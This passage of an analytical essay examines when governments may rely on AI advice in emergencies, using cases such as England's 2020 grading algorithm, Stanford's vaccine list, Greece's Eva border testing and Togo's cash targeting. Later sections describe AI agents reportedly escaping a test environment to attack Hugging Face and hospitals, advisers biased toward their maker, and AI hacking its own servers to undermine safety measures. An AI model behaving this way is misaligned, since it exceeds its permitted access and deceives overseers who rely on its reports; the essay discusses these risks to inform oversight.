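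The reversal came four days after the results, but 152 days after the exams were cancelled. It undid most of the damage on paper, and the government lifted its cap on student numbers so universities could take more students. It couldn't fully undo the damage for students who had already given up a place, and it left the cohort with much higher grades than the previous year's.

*Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2021) found that the grading models used in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all failed to win public confidence, although they differed in their details. The regulator thought the exam bodies had acted with integrity and that the task would have been very hard for anybody, but it also identified choices that made things worse. The bodies mostly checked results in aggregate and relied on appeals to catch odd individual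 cases. They did not publish the full method until results day, partly because they were still developing it and partly because they feared that schools would change their grades in response. Where they tested public opinion, they asked about the process but not about how it might affect individuals.

More checking was probably possible. At five minutes each, reviewing the 25,000 or so grades that had dropped by two or more would have taken about 2,100 hours, or a week's work for roughly 50 people. The reviewers would have needed evidence such as mock results, and five minutes might have been too short. But Ofqual had spent almost five months preparing the results, and it was obvious that newspapers would look for students whose grades had dropped this far.

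Some of the anger rested on misunderstandings. Exam boards use statistics to set grade boundaries every year, but few people know this, and the Office for Statistics Regulation thinks many assumed in 2020 that a machine had taken over. The exam bodies' analyses also found that gaps between richer and poorer students had not widened, but many people believed the system had marked poorer students down. Better publicity might have corrected these beliefs, but it would not have helped a student ranked eighteenth in a class where the calculation allowed only 17 Bs.

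In September, Taylor told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was believing the public would ever accept the system, according to BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, had already resigned.

### The first vaccines at Stanford

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine had 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine for staff in the first round. It ranked employees with a formula that gave points for age, for how common infection was among people in the same job and department, and for the exposure risks listed in state guidance. MIT Technology Review published the details of the formula, which was short enough to work out by hand.

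The list included only seven of the more than 1,300 residents and fellows, the junior doctors who did much of the work on the COVID wards. Most were young, which lowered their scores. They also rotated between departments, so the records listed no fixed workplace for many of them, and without one the formula had no infection rate to use. Some senior staff who rarely saw infected patients did qualify.

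The residents protested in the hospital on 18 December. Managers at first blamed the algorithm, then apologised and changed the plan the same day. The chief residents claimed that leaders had known about the error for several days and chosen not to fix it before announcing the list.

Stanford's formula worked as designed. Its list included only seven junior doctors. Counting them would have taken a few minutes, and the total would have looked wrong to anyone who knew how the hospital worked. The episode is a small, unusually clear case of managers blaming a system for a choice they had made themselves.

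### Border tests in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece needed tourists but had far too few tests for everyone who arrived. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) describe Eva, the system they built with the Greek government to allocate the tests. Eva ran at all of the country's entry points from early August until the start of November.

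Each household filled in a form at least a day before arriving, giving its country and region of departure and its members' ages and sexes. Eva used this information to sort travellers into types and estimated each type's infection rate from recent test results. It then allocated most of the next day's tests to the types with the highest estimated rates and some to types with little data, because a country may look safe only because nobody has tested its travellers lately. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between the slot machine that has paid best and one that might be better. Laboratories returned most results within two days, and Eva used them to improve its next estimates.

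Bastani and colleagues, who developed Eva, estimate that it found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests, and two to four times as many in the peak weeks, when tests were scarcest. They also estimate that it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing based on published figures, such as each country's cases per head, would have. These estimates are less certain than results from a trial would be, because no border post tested travellers at random for comparison.

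Eva allocated tests on its own, but it only made recommendations about which countries' travellers should have to show a negative test before departure. Officials made that decision, which had larger consequences because the requirement could force a family to cancel its holiday.

### Emergency cash in Togo

Togo, in West Africa, declared a state of emergency at the start of April 2020. About a week later, its Novissi scheme began paying cash to people who had lost their income. Officials needed a rule they could apply at once, so they used a recent voter register that recorded people's occupations to identify informal workers around the capital, Lomé. Workers could claim by dialling a short code on a basic phone.

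When the charity GiveDirectly offered money to extend the scheme to poor rural areas, the occupation rule was of little use because most people there were farmers. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe its replacement in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*. They used satellite images and survey data to pick out the country's 100 poorest cantons (small administrative districts). They then surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living standards and trained a model to predict these from patterns of phone use. The scheme offered payments to phone subscribers in those cantons whose spending the model estimated at below 1.25 dollars a day. Recipients got roughly 13 to 16 dollars a month for five months.

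Aiken and colleagues judged the phone model by how many poor people it wrongly left out. It reduced these errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with the options the government had been considering, which would have paid everyone in certain places. It would have made 9 to 35 per cent more errors than a full register of households' circumstances, but Togo had no such register and could not have built one during the emergency.

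By the same estimates, the model still missed roughly half of the people it was meant to reach. It could not identify anyone without a phone, and the phone records of people who borrowed a relative's phone would have been misleading.

### Why two failed and two did not

The table compares the cases on four features that plausibly affected how people reacted.

| Case | Could officials undo it? | Could losers see their loss? | Route of appeal | Could anyone check the results quickly? |
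|---|---|---|---|---|
| English grades | Mostly, though some university places had gone | Yes, by comparing the grade with the teachers' one | Through schools, under rules that changed after results day | No, because there was no exam |
| Stanford vaccines | Yes, the same day | Yes, by looking at who was on the list | Protest | Yes, by counting |
| Greek border tests | Yes, with the next day's arrivals | Hardly | Little need, since most results came in two days | Yes, in the laboratory |
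| Togolese cash | Partly, through later payments | Hardly | Difficult, since a score from phone records is hard to dispute | Partly, by survey |

Being able to reverse a decision limited the harm but evidently did not prevent the outcry. Stanford could reverse its decision within hours, yet doctors still protested in its corridors. Being able to check the results also gave no protection unless somebody did so. The Greek system, Eva, had the advantage of routine checks. If it overestimated infection among travellers from one country, the next few days' tests would show the error, whether or not anyone complained.

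The explanation that best fits the outcomes is how visible each system's losers were. Every English student with a lowered grade could find out what the teachers had proposed, and the difference was easy to explain to a journalist. In Togo, a poor farmer whom the model had missed learned only that she did not qualify. She had no earlier promise to compare this with and could not find out her score. In Greece, the people who lost most later caught the virus from a traveller whom Eva had not tested, and they could not have known this.

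Systems that drew less protest were not necessarily more legitimate. A missing payment may have done more harm than a missing grade. A government that wanted to avoid trouble could also wrongly conclude that it should prefer systems whose mistakes nobody can see. Protest is a weaker sign of public opinion in Togo than in England, since the same family has ruled Togo since 1967 and opponents take real risks.

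The cases also differed in what the software replaced. Greek and Togolese officials had no good way of choosing, so even an imperfect model was an improvement. Nearly all English students had teachers who knew their work. The model overrode those teachers' grades for almost two in five A-level entries, and people resent losing something promised more than they appreciate a fairer average.

The four cases differ in too many ways to tell how much each feature contributed. Haste is also an incomplete explanation. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare-benefit system, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, failed in similar ways without any emergency. The English grades were not rushed in the way the hospital order would be, because the regulator had months to publish its method, hear objections and look at individual cases.

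### How people judge AI decisions in surveys

Survey experiments can hold constant factors that differ between real cases. Researchers randomly assign people to groups that read slightly different descriptions of a decision, so any difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording or from chance.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in the UK about AI in government. Each person read three short scenarios, one about taxes, one about welfare benefits and one about assessing whether a defendant should get bail. Some versions described officials doing the work as they do now, and others described an AI system doing it with clear benefits. The remaining versions listed the same benefits and added a drawback: the government could no longer manage without the AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions,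 or nobody could see how it reached them. After each scenario, participants answered questions about trust and control on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version of the scenario | Feeling of losing control | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 | 3.21 |
| AI with benefits | About 4.5 | 3.71 |
| AI, government dependent on it | 5.43 | Below the officials' version |
| AI, decisions hard to challenge | 5.36 | Below the officials' version |
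| AI, reasoning hard to see | 5.43 | Below the officials' version |

Even a purely favourable description of AI increased people's feeling that they were losing control over decisions by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while it raised their trust in government by about a third of a standard deviation. Reading about a drawback increased the feeling of lost control much more, by between 0.84 and 0.89 standard deviations. The share of people who felt a loss of control, meaning an average answer above the middle of the scale, rose from 45 per cent when officials did the work to 82 per cent when the government depended on AI. Between 66 and 71 per cent of those who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

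Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success". They expect governments to adopt AI because it works and then lose support as people come to understand what they have given up. The experiment can't show that happening over time, because respondents took a median of six and a half minutes to complete the survey. No version described human officials with the same drawbacks, although ordinary bureaucracies can be opaque and hard to challenge, so it is unclear how much of the reaction was to AI and how much to being unable to appeal. Also, one of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". Someone who had just read that AI makes government more efficient might agree with that without trusting it more in other respects.

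Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, measured legitimacy more directly. They asked 572 people about decisions on the EU's budget, distinguishing who decides, how they decide and how good the result is. One group read that the EU's political institutions decided as they do now, another that an AI system decided alone, and a third that politicians decided with the help of AI. People considered the present arrangement the most democratic, but they rated the process and results about as highly when AI helped politicians as when politicians decided alone. They tended to consider decisions made by AI alone illegitimate.

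Starke and Lünich's finding of no difference should be treated with some caution because, with three groups of about 190 people, their experiment would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. It could easily have missed an effect as large as the loss of control that Wuttke and colleagues found under favourable AI, which was 0.25.

Both studies suggest that people accept AI advice more readily if a human decides. *Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) supports this with a third experiment, which used short scenarios. People thought an algorithm's decision more legitimate when a human supervised it, even when they knew that the system would probably make significant errors. Supervision helped most with important decisions such as parole. Because reviewers often accept wrong advice, a ministry could therefore make its decisions seem more legitimate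 by adding a human sign-off that catches few errors and gives the people bound by those decisions almost no added protection.

### What is missing on urgency

In these three experiments, people judged decisions about tax returns, budgets and parole, but none of the experiments varied how urgent the decision was. There is too little direct evidence to assume that an emergency makes people more or less willing to accept decisions by AI.

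The nearest evidence on whether a crisis makes people more accepting of algorithmic decisions concerns emergency powers in general. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan and colleagues) reports surveys of hundreds of thousands of people in 15 countries during the pandemic. Many respondents were willing to give up some civil liberties for better public health. People more exposed to health risks were more willing, though poorer people were less so. Willingness declined as the pandemic went on and then levelled off. If attitudes to AI follow the same pattern, the public might tolerate a ministry's use of it more in the first days of an attack than in the second month. But the surveys asked about restrictions that governments impose, not about who or what recommends them. Students and parents in England rejected algorithmic grades while the pandemic was still going on, which suggests that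 tolerance has limits.

A better test would be simple to run. Researchers could describe the order to disconnect a region's hospitals to 2,000 people, telling half that the virus would spread within an hour and half that it would take a week. In each group, some people would be told that an official had checked the AI's advice, and others that the official had approved it without checking. The results would show whether urgency makes people care less about checking or just makes them more willing to accept a brief check. The scenario would still be hypothetical, and people may feel differently when their own operation is cancelled.

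Even a clear result would measure only whether people believe an authority is legitimate, and Ofqual's case shows that this belief can be far from the truth. The regulator had acted on directions from ministers who had the power to give them, had consulted the public on its approach, and had a serious argument that its method treated schools more evenly than teachers' grades did. Many people still rejected the results, partly for good reasons, such as the lack of a workable appeal, and partly because they did not know how statistics affect grades in a normal year. They then accepted teachers' grades that the regulator considered unfair to students at schools that graded more strictly.

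People can also approve too easily. If 80 per cent of survey respondents supported an AI-recommended disconnection because they thought there was only an hour left, the ministry would learn that it could probably act without a large protest. But their support would not authorise the order, any more than a simulated public's would, and most of them would not depend on the hospitals concerned.

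## When an emergency justifies heavier reliance on AI

High approval in a survey would not authorise the hospital order, but if the ministry spends five more days consulting to get better authority, some patients may die because of the delay. The argument for relying more heavily on AI advice in an emergency starts from this risk, and most of it long predates computers.

### Locke's prerogative

Locke based government on consent, yet his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) also gives rulers a power he called prerogative, which lets them act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". He argued that rulers need this power because legislatures do not sit all the time, they have too many members to act quickly, and laws cannot provide for every accident.

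Locke reconciled prerogative with consent by treating it as a power that people permit. They seldom question a ruler's discretion while he uses it for their good, and they can limit it by law when he doesn't. Locke denied that such limits take anything from the ruler, since he never had a right to harm the people. On this view, a minister may disconnect hospitals without clear statutory power if the order protects patients and people accept it afterwards. If an AI system can detect the danger before any official does, a minister who ignores its advice arguably fails the people whom prerogative is meant to protect.

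Locke repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because worse successors claimed the same latitude as a right. A run of good AI advice could have a similar effect, because later officials might follow it out of habit instead of checking it carefully as the first official would have.

Locke had no satisfactory answer to the question of who decides whether a ruler has used prerogative well. If the legislature can meet only when the ruler calls it, he wrote, there is "no judge on earth", and the people can only "appeal to heaven", which in the last resort meant rebellion. A modern parliament that meets automatically after an emergency order is a much better judge, but only if it can find out what happened.

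### Legislatures that come too late

The American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2009) doubt that legislatures can do much in a crisis even when they meet. Their paper, *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, compares the US government's responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They adopt Carl Schmitt's claim that legislatures "come too late". Before a crisis, members know little about it and no group has a strong incentive to push a bill about a distant danger. Once the crisis begins, a legislature has too many members and too much procedure to manage it.

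The executive therefore acts first, often under an old statute. In 2008, the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, used a 1932 law to lend to failing firms. Congress then granted new powers because its members knew how little they understood and saw no alternative but to "hand the reins to the executive and hope for the best". The courts were slower still, and the Supreme Court did not rule on the merits of the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004. When it ruled against the government in 2006 and 2008, it gave detainees at Guantánamo Bay more legal process but did not order anyone's release.

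If Posner and Vermeule are right, the advance authorisation that the hospital official relies on will often not exist. An executive that has to act anyway might as well act on the best analysis available, which may come from AI. Posner and Vermeule did not draw this conclusion, since they wrote long before a ministry could use a language model to draft an order.

Their evidence is less one-sided than their conclusion. They accept that President Bush's administration partly lost control of the legislation in 2001, and that in 2008 Congress rejected the first bank rescue bill and added oversight to the second. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of their later book, opens with the treasury secretary on one knee, begging the Speaker of the House for legislation as a White House meeting broke up in disarray on 25 September 2008. He needed money that only Congress could provide.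 A ministry that wants to disconnect hospitals needs very little money, so its parliament would have less bargaining power than Congress had in 2008.

Success also tends to quieten complaints. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* predicts that people will accept successful improvisations as legitimate, but denies that this excuses everything the government did. Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, said its rescue of the bank Bear Stearns went to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". Acceptance after a success resembles Locke's point about acquiescence, but it is perceived legitimacy, and it comes too late to guide an official who does not yet know whether the order will work.

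### A better-advised pandemic

Carl Shulman makes the most detailed case for trusting AI advisers in his 80,000 Hours interview. He goes through the COVID-19 pandemic stage by stage, imagining that leaders had honest and very capable AI advisers, much better than today's.

| Stage | What went wrong, in Shulman's view | What AI advisers would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | Governments knew that coronaviruses were a threat and spent too little on prevention | Shown that even 100 billion dollars a year was worth spending, since the pandemic cost more than 10 trillion |
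| First cases | Officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news | Pieced together local reports and told national leaders how much damage to expect |
| Early spread in the US | The federal health agency's own test failed, and it blocked other tests | Warned the president what the delay would cost and pressed for a working test |
| Buying vaccines | Governments spent too little, and European countries haggled over prices | Shown that spending ten times as much would pay for itself |
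| Vaccine trials | Nobody ran early trials that deliberately infected volunteers, and regulators took weekends off | Identified each cause of delay and how to remove it |
| Vaccination | Many American conservatives came to distrust vaccines | Given the same honest advice through a system that conservatives trusted |

Most of these gains would come from better judgment and persuasion, and few from faster drafting. AI advisers could also track an order's progress. Shulman thinks that a president who wanted vaccines sooner could not place enough trusted experts throughout the system to make it happen, and that AI would end this shortage.

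Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that some social questions may have no knowable answer without experiments, that people often distrust good sources, and that politics is partly a contest for power. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such matters better than others, so there is something to know. He added that advisers need not convince everybody if they convince the people in charge, and that if even 5 per cent of voters took good advice seriously, they could have a large effect on a close election.

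Shulman's account benefits from hindsight, because he chose failures whose remedies are now fairly clear. An adviser in January 2020 would also have had to avoid recommending drastic action against outbreaks that came to nothing. In Shulman's account, the adviser also tells the president which policy would help him win re-election. Shulman says that in 2020 this policy was to speed up the vaccine, which also served the public. But a president's interests will not always match the public's, and an adviser that served the president so well could then do a lot of harm.

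### Falling behind

Avoiding AI could also weaken a government's right to rule. *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in adopting AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. The faster AI improves, the more a given delay in adoption matters.

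Forethought thinks a growing gap would threaten the legitimacy of democratic institutions in two ways. The government might fail to protect people from disasters that AI causes or speeds up. It might also lose the ability to supervise companies that understand the technology far better than their regulators do, so voters would elect a government that controls less of what affects them. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, call this outcome an "absent Leviathan". They also warn of a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses very capable AI to watch and control everyone.

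This argument gives only limited support to heavier reliance. Forethought warns that a government that adopts AI late, during a crisis, will cut corners on testing and security. It therefore recommends adopting AI steadily beforehand, and a ministry that had done so would know much more about which advice to trust. A ministry also needs a clear process for acting on what a good system finds. Bullock and colleagues mention a field study in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no such process.

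### Who decides that there is an emergency

Prerogative and executive discretion both depend on someone deciding that the situation is exceptional. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever makes that decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* (2010), if no law constrains the decision, whoever can declare an exception also decides what counts as one. Criddle (2010), in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, quotes Schmitt's view that the sovereign must decide both "whether there is an extreme emergency" and "what must be done to eliminate it".

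In the hospital case, the AI system comes close to deciding both, because it forecasts that the virus will reach the next region within the hour and recommends the disconnection. If the forecast is too early, the official may skip checks that there was time to make. This could happen even if the system isn't malicious. If its developers penalised missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, it would tend to forecast that viruses will arrive earlier than they do.

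Schmitt thought that the law could do little about this, because nobody can predict what an emergency will be like or what it will require. He argued that the law can at most name who decides. But constitutions do set conditions for emergencies and limits on emergency measures, as South Africa's does. According to the encyclopedia, many Western democracies have nobody who could suspend the whole legal order, and it would be odd to conclude that they don't have one.

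If the law can name who decides, as Schmitt concedes, it can also name one body to confirm the emergency and another to choose the response. An engineer who does not use the AI system could estimate how fast the virus is spreading while the official considers how to respond. Separating these judgments would take a few minutes longer, but neither the system nor the official could create the emergency that justifies their own power.

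### Knowing best

The political philosopher David Estlund would say that even if the emergency is real and the AI system's advice is better than the official's own judgment, neither the system nor those who run it gain a right to rule. He made this argument about experts in a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought that voters were systematically wrong about economics and that experts should have more influence. Estlund asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and called the step from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy."

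As the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians explains, Estlund accepts that political questions can have true answers and that some people know more of them than others, but he denies that knowing more justifies ruling. If it did, and Catholicism were true, Catholics would have a right to govern everyone else. In Estlund's view, expertise can support authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. A reasonable person could refuse to obey educated voters or economists because they might have a bias that nobody has thought to check for. The same worry applies to a language model, whose developers cannot list everything it learned in training.

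In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says that some bosses are legitimate, but that "because I know best" is not a good enough reason for authority. Caplan replied that it seems a better reason than "because there are more of us", and he suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy is right. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would also defeat democracy, since reasonable people can object to majority rule.

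Caplan's reply is strongest when people disagree about facts. By tomorrow, for example, everyone will know whether a virus reached the next region within the hour. People with very different politics could check the AI system's past forecasts and agree on how often they were right, but no such check would let them agree on how many cancelled operations are worth one protected hospital. Estlund's test therefore allows heavy reliance on a system's forecasts if the evidence for them is public, but much less reliance on its choices between one patient's risk and another's.

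His objection is also weaker when a legitimate official decides to follow the advice. The statute and the appointment give the official authority, and the AI system only informs the decision. This defence fails if the official cannot refuse in practice, for example because there is no time to read the recommendation.

### What delay costs

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much of the dispute is about accuracy. A government can act on an AI recommendation today, or it can wait five days for people to reach their own conclusion. Each day of delay costs 10, in whatever unit the government uses to add up harm, so waiting costs 50. The AI is wrong 10 percentage points more often than the people would be, say 25 per cent of the time instead of 15. Then:

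extra expected loss = difference in error rates × cost of an error

If an error causes a loss of 300, acting on the AI's advice adds an expected loss of 0.10 × 300 = 30. Waiting causes a loss of 50, so the government should rely on the AI. If an error causes a loss of 2,000, the extra expected loss is 200 and the government should wait.

| Cost of an error | Extra expected loss from relying on AI | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
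|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 50 | Rely on AI |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | No difference |
| 2,000 | 200 | 50 | Wait |

When an error costs 2,000, waiting still costs less unless the delay exceeds 20 days or the gap in error rates is below 2.5 percentage points. Urgency alone therefore does not justify heavier reliance on AI. A government needs rough estimates of all four figures, and in a new kind of crisis the error rates are the hardest to estimate.

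The comparison also leaves out anything the government could do while it waits. Suppose a temporary measure, like the half-hour block on traffic between regions, prevents 8 of the 10 units of daily harm but does 3 units of harm a day itself. Waiting five days then results in 5 × (2 + 3) = 25 units of harm, less than the 30 from relying on the AI when an error does 300. A good temporary measure can therefore make waiting the better choice even where the table shows less harm from reliance.

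Suppose instead that the AI is wrong 5 percentage points *less* often than people. Relying on it avoids the loss of 50 from delay and also reduces the expected loss from errors, by 15 if an error causes a loss of 300 and by 100 if it causes a loss of 2,000. The case for the AI gets stronger as the decision becomes more serious, and any positive figures would give the same result. Anyone who accepts the figures and still objects to relying on the AI is objecting on grounds of legitimacy alone.

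The model could also include a loss of legitimacy. If acting without proper consent counts as a loss of 40, waiting becomes the better choice in the case where an error causes a loss of 300, because 30 + 40 is more than 50. This fits the looser version of the legitimacy floor, in which a government may give up some legitimacy if waiting would do more harm. On the strict version, a missing condition rules the option out however good the other figures are. Nobody knows how to measure the 40, and waiting also reduces legitimacy if people die while the government completes its procedures. The model is still useful because people who use it have to say whether they are disputing the AI's accuracy, the harm from an error or the government's right to act.

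### Conditions for relying more heavily

The arguments so far suggest seven conditions.

| Condition | What it is for | Check in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Real urgency | Shows that waiting does harm | An engineer confirms the forecast without using the AI system |
| Reversibility | Limits the cost of an error | Technicians can reconnect the machines |
| Record on similar decisions | Gives evidence of the error rate | The ministry has tested the system on comparable attacks |
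| Advance authorisation | Provides consent | A statute covers both the order and the use of AI advice |
| A named person who answers | Provides accountability | The official who signs must explain the decision to Parliament |
| An end date | Stops emergency reliance from becoming routine | The order and the system's special access lapse after two days |
| An independent adviser | Keeps the advice from serving somebody else | The supplier has no stake in what caused the attack |

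Contestation has no row of its own because it depends on two others, the end date and reversibility. An end date guarantees another decision at which hospitals can object, and reversibility makes it worthwhile to object before then.

Reversibility can change the model's result. Suppose the loss of 2,000 from a wrong measure builds up evenly over 20 days. If officials notice the error and undo the measure after two days, the loss is only 200, and the extra expected loss falls from 200 to 20. The government should then act at once. This holds only if officials check for mistakes, because a measure they could reverse but never review causes as much loss as a permanent one.

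A record of good advice is weaker evidence than it seems. If a system has made no mistakes in *n* similar cases, its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95 per cent confidence. After 50 correct recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. If people are wrong 2 per cent of the time, the AI could be wrong 4 percentage points more often than they are. With a loss of 2,000 per error, the extra expected loss could be as much as 80, which is more than the loss of 50 from waiting. The government would need about 70 cases like the new one, all without error, before it could be reasonably sure that relying on the AI would lose less than waiting.

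This requirement is hardest to meet in the emergencies where people will most want AI advice. A new type of attack leaves officials with little time and few comparable cases. During an AI takeoff, the system might be only weeks old.

Meeting six of the seven conditions should not be enough to justify heavier reliance on AI. If there is no real urgency, officials can still use the AI's analysis, but they have no reason to skip their own. An irreversible order needs a much better record and clearer authority than a half-hour block on traffic. When the emergency is real and no statute covers it, the executive may still act under Locke's argument, but the official should take the smallest reversible measure that will gain time and immediately ask Parliament to ratify it.

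The pandemic cases fit these conditions fairly well. Greece's border tests were urgent, officials could change them the next day, and laboratory results quickly gave the system a track record. England's exam regulator had nearly five months, so urgency did not excuse releasing thousands of large downgrades without individual checks. But the outcomes of these cases were already known, which makes it easy to draw up conditions that fit them. It would be fairer to test the conditions in an emergency exercise and see whether they stop good decisions as well as bad ones.

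### When AI causes the crisis

Independence matters most when an AI system is the source of the danger. Suppose investigators suspect the hospital virus came from AI agents that escaped from a company's test environment, and the ministry's advisory system runs on a model from the same company. The system might recommend disconnecting the hospitals rather than ordering the company to shut down its own servers, which would cost the company much more but might be much better for patients.

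Forethought warns that officials may unknowingly rely on AI systems that somebody has shaped, perhaps subtly, to advance an agenda. A system's advice could also favour its maker without anyone at the company planning it. For instance, a company might train its model to avoid speculating about the company's legal liability, and that could be enough to keep a shutdown off the list of options. Shulman's example of a chatbot that recommends rules favourable to its maker raises the same doubt in ordinary times, when officials at least have months to get a second opinion.

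The ministry can't ignore the company, which may hold the only useful evidence. In July 2026, only OpenAI could have found out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It would be sensible for the company to provide its logs and make its engineers available to answer questions, while someone else assesses the evidence and recommends what to do. Even an independent adviser can still reach the company's conclusion if the company selects the evidence, and OpenAI chose which days METR and Redwood Research examined in their investigation.

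A different supplier's system may still have the same weaknesses, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and may rely on the same software and data centres. Suppose two systems are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1 per cent of cases. If half of each system's mistakes come from a shared weakness, both are wrong in about 5 per cent. Agreement between the systems will reassure the official, but it will be much weaker evidence than it looks.

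If the adviser is a copy of the model causing the trouble, it may share whatever made that model do harm. Shulman worries that AI capable of improving itself might hack the servers on which it runs and undermine its developers' safety measures. In such a crisis, the incident reports could be false as well as incomplete. An official would learn more by telephoning a hospital or sending an engineer to look at a machine than by asking a third AI system to read the same reports.

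Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents is an encouraging example, although it does not show how the ministry's case would turn out. The company reportedly used an open-weight Chinese model, which anybody can download and run on their own computers. No supplier can switch off or secretly update a downloaded copy during a crisis. But even a model that is independent of the company at fault may come from a developer with its own interest in the outcome. That developer could have trained in behaviour that nobody has found, and a Western health ministry might worry about relying on a model from a rival country.

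### Whose adviser is it?

An AI system that is independent of the company at fault can still serve whoever controls it. Shulman expects national leaders to have AI advisers that their allies or subordinates have built or at least audited. This would help a president trust the advice, but it would give the opposition good reason to distrust it. In an emergency, a government could present an order that benefits its own party as an AI's neutral conclusion.

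Posner and Vermeule (2007) examine a version of this problem without AI in *The Credible Executive*. They point out that an honest president and a dishonest one can give the same reasons for a policy, and the public often can't check them. If voters trust neither, an honest president lacks powers that voters would gladly grant if they knew he was honest. Posner and Vermeule suggest that honest leaders do something that dishonest ones would have much more reason to avoid. For example, Franklin Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy departments, where they saw inside information and could have raised the alarm if his strategy had departed from the public interest.

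A health minister could similarly let opposition parties appoint engineers to inspect the AI system, read its logs and put the same question to a system of their own. This would be very awkward for a minister who planned to manipulate the advice, while an honest one would lose little. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge that such measures reduce a president's control. They would also give more people the chance to leak the ministry's unfinished plans to an attacker.

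Shulman suggests similar arrangements for AI in the police and the armed forces, where the danger is a coup. He wants several parties to audit the systems jointly, a large majority to approve the principles on which they act, and courts to be able to respond very quickly to violations. His model for shared control is the US Federal Election Commission, which must include members of both parties. But the commission often deadlocks, because no more than three of its six members may belong to one party and most important decisions need four votes. For the hospitals, both parties could approve the system in advance and inspect it afterwards, while one official decides during the hour.

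### Companies that pause themselves

The company in an AI crisis can often act before any government does, by pausing its own system. It should not need a public mandate to stop a dangerous test, even though nobody elected its directors to decide how much risk the public should bear, because stopping is quick and usually reversible. If OpenAI had halted its evaluation after the alert in June 2026, few people, if any, would have objected that the public had not consented.

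Continuing and restarting are harder to justify as private decisions because other people bear much of the risk. If a company's agents have broken into hospitals, the hospitals have a strong claim to be heard before the company resumes the same tests, and a regulator should be able to refuse permission. Without such a regulator, the company judges its own precautions and has a commercial reason to find them good enough.

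A pause can also do harm. If a company switches off the model behind the ministry's advisory system, the official loses that system in the middle of the emergency. Companies could warn governments before such a pause and keep a restricted version running for essential services. If even a restricted version would be too dangerous, the ministry needs staff who can manage without the system.

Shulman is sceptical of voluntary pauses in AI research for a different reason. He thinks time will be most valuable once AI can automate its own improvement, when having two years instead of two months for safety work could make an enormous difference. Companies that pause early may use up a limited willingness to pause, and the political will for stronger measures should be greater once the evidence is clear. He sees a stronger case for binding international controls nearer the critical period, which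 would also apply to competitors who had no intention of pausing. His argument relies on a political forecast, and clear evidence might come too late. It also concerns long pauses in development, so it is not a reason to keep running a system that is attacking somebody.

### What governments had arranged by December 2026

The official responses to the incidents of 2026 were mostly meant to get information from companies, as with Australia's planned duty to report AI breaches, or to make it possible to stop their systems, as with the "kill switch" that California was considering. These measures could bring earlier warnings or give officials more ways to respond, but they do not settle whose AI system a government should consult when its usual supplier is under suspicion.

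A ministry could prepare for that situation fairly cheaply by keeping contracts with two unrelated suppliers, running an open-weight model on its own computers, and testing all three systems on the same invented attacks to see how often they make the same mistake. Forethought also proposes "emergency teams" of AI experts whom a government could borrow in a crisis. Many qualified people will have worked for the large AI companies and may own shares in them, so the ministry should ask about this when it chooses team members, because there will be no time during an attack.

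These preparations depend on having several good systems to choose from. Forethought expects the development of the most capable AI to become more concentrated. If one company moved far ahead, a government might have no other system able to check that company's advice, and the official would be relying on an interested party. The official could still act on a recommendation for a short, reversible measure whose effects people can see. But the advice would not meet the condition of independence for an order that would last for weeks or cause irreversible harm, and a better forecast from the same company could not make up for that.
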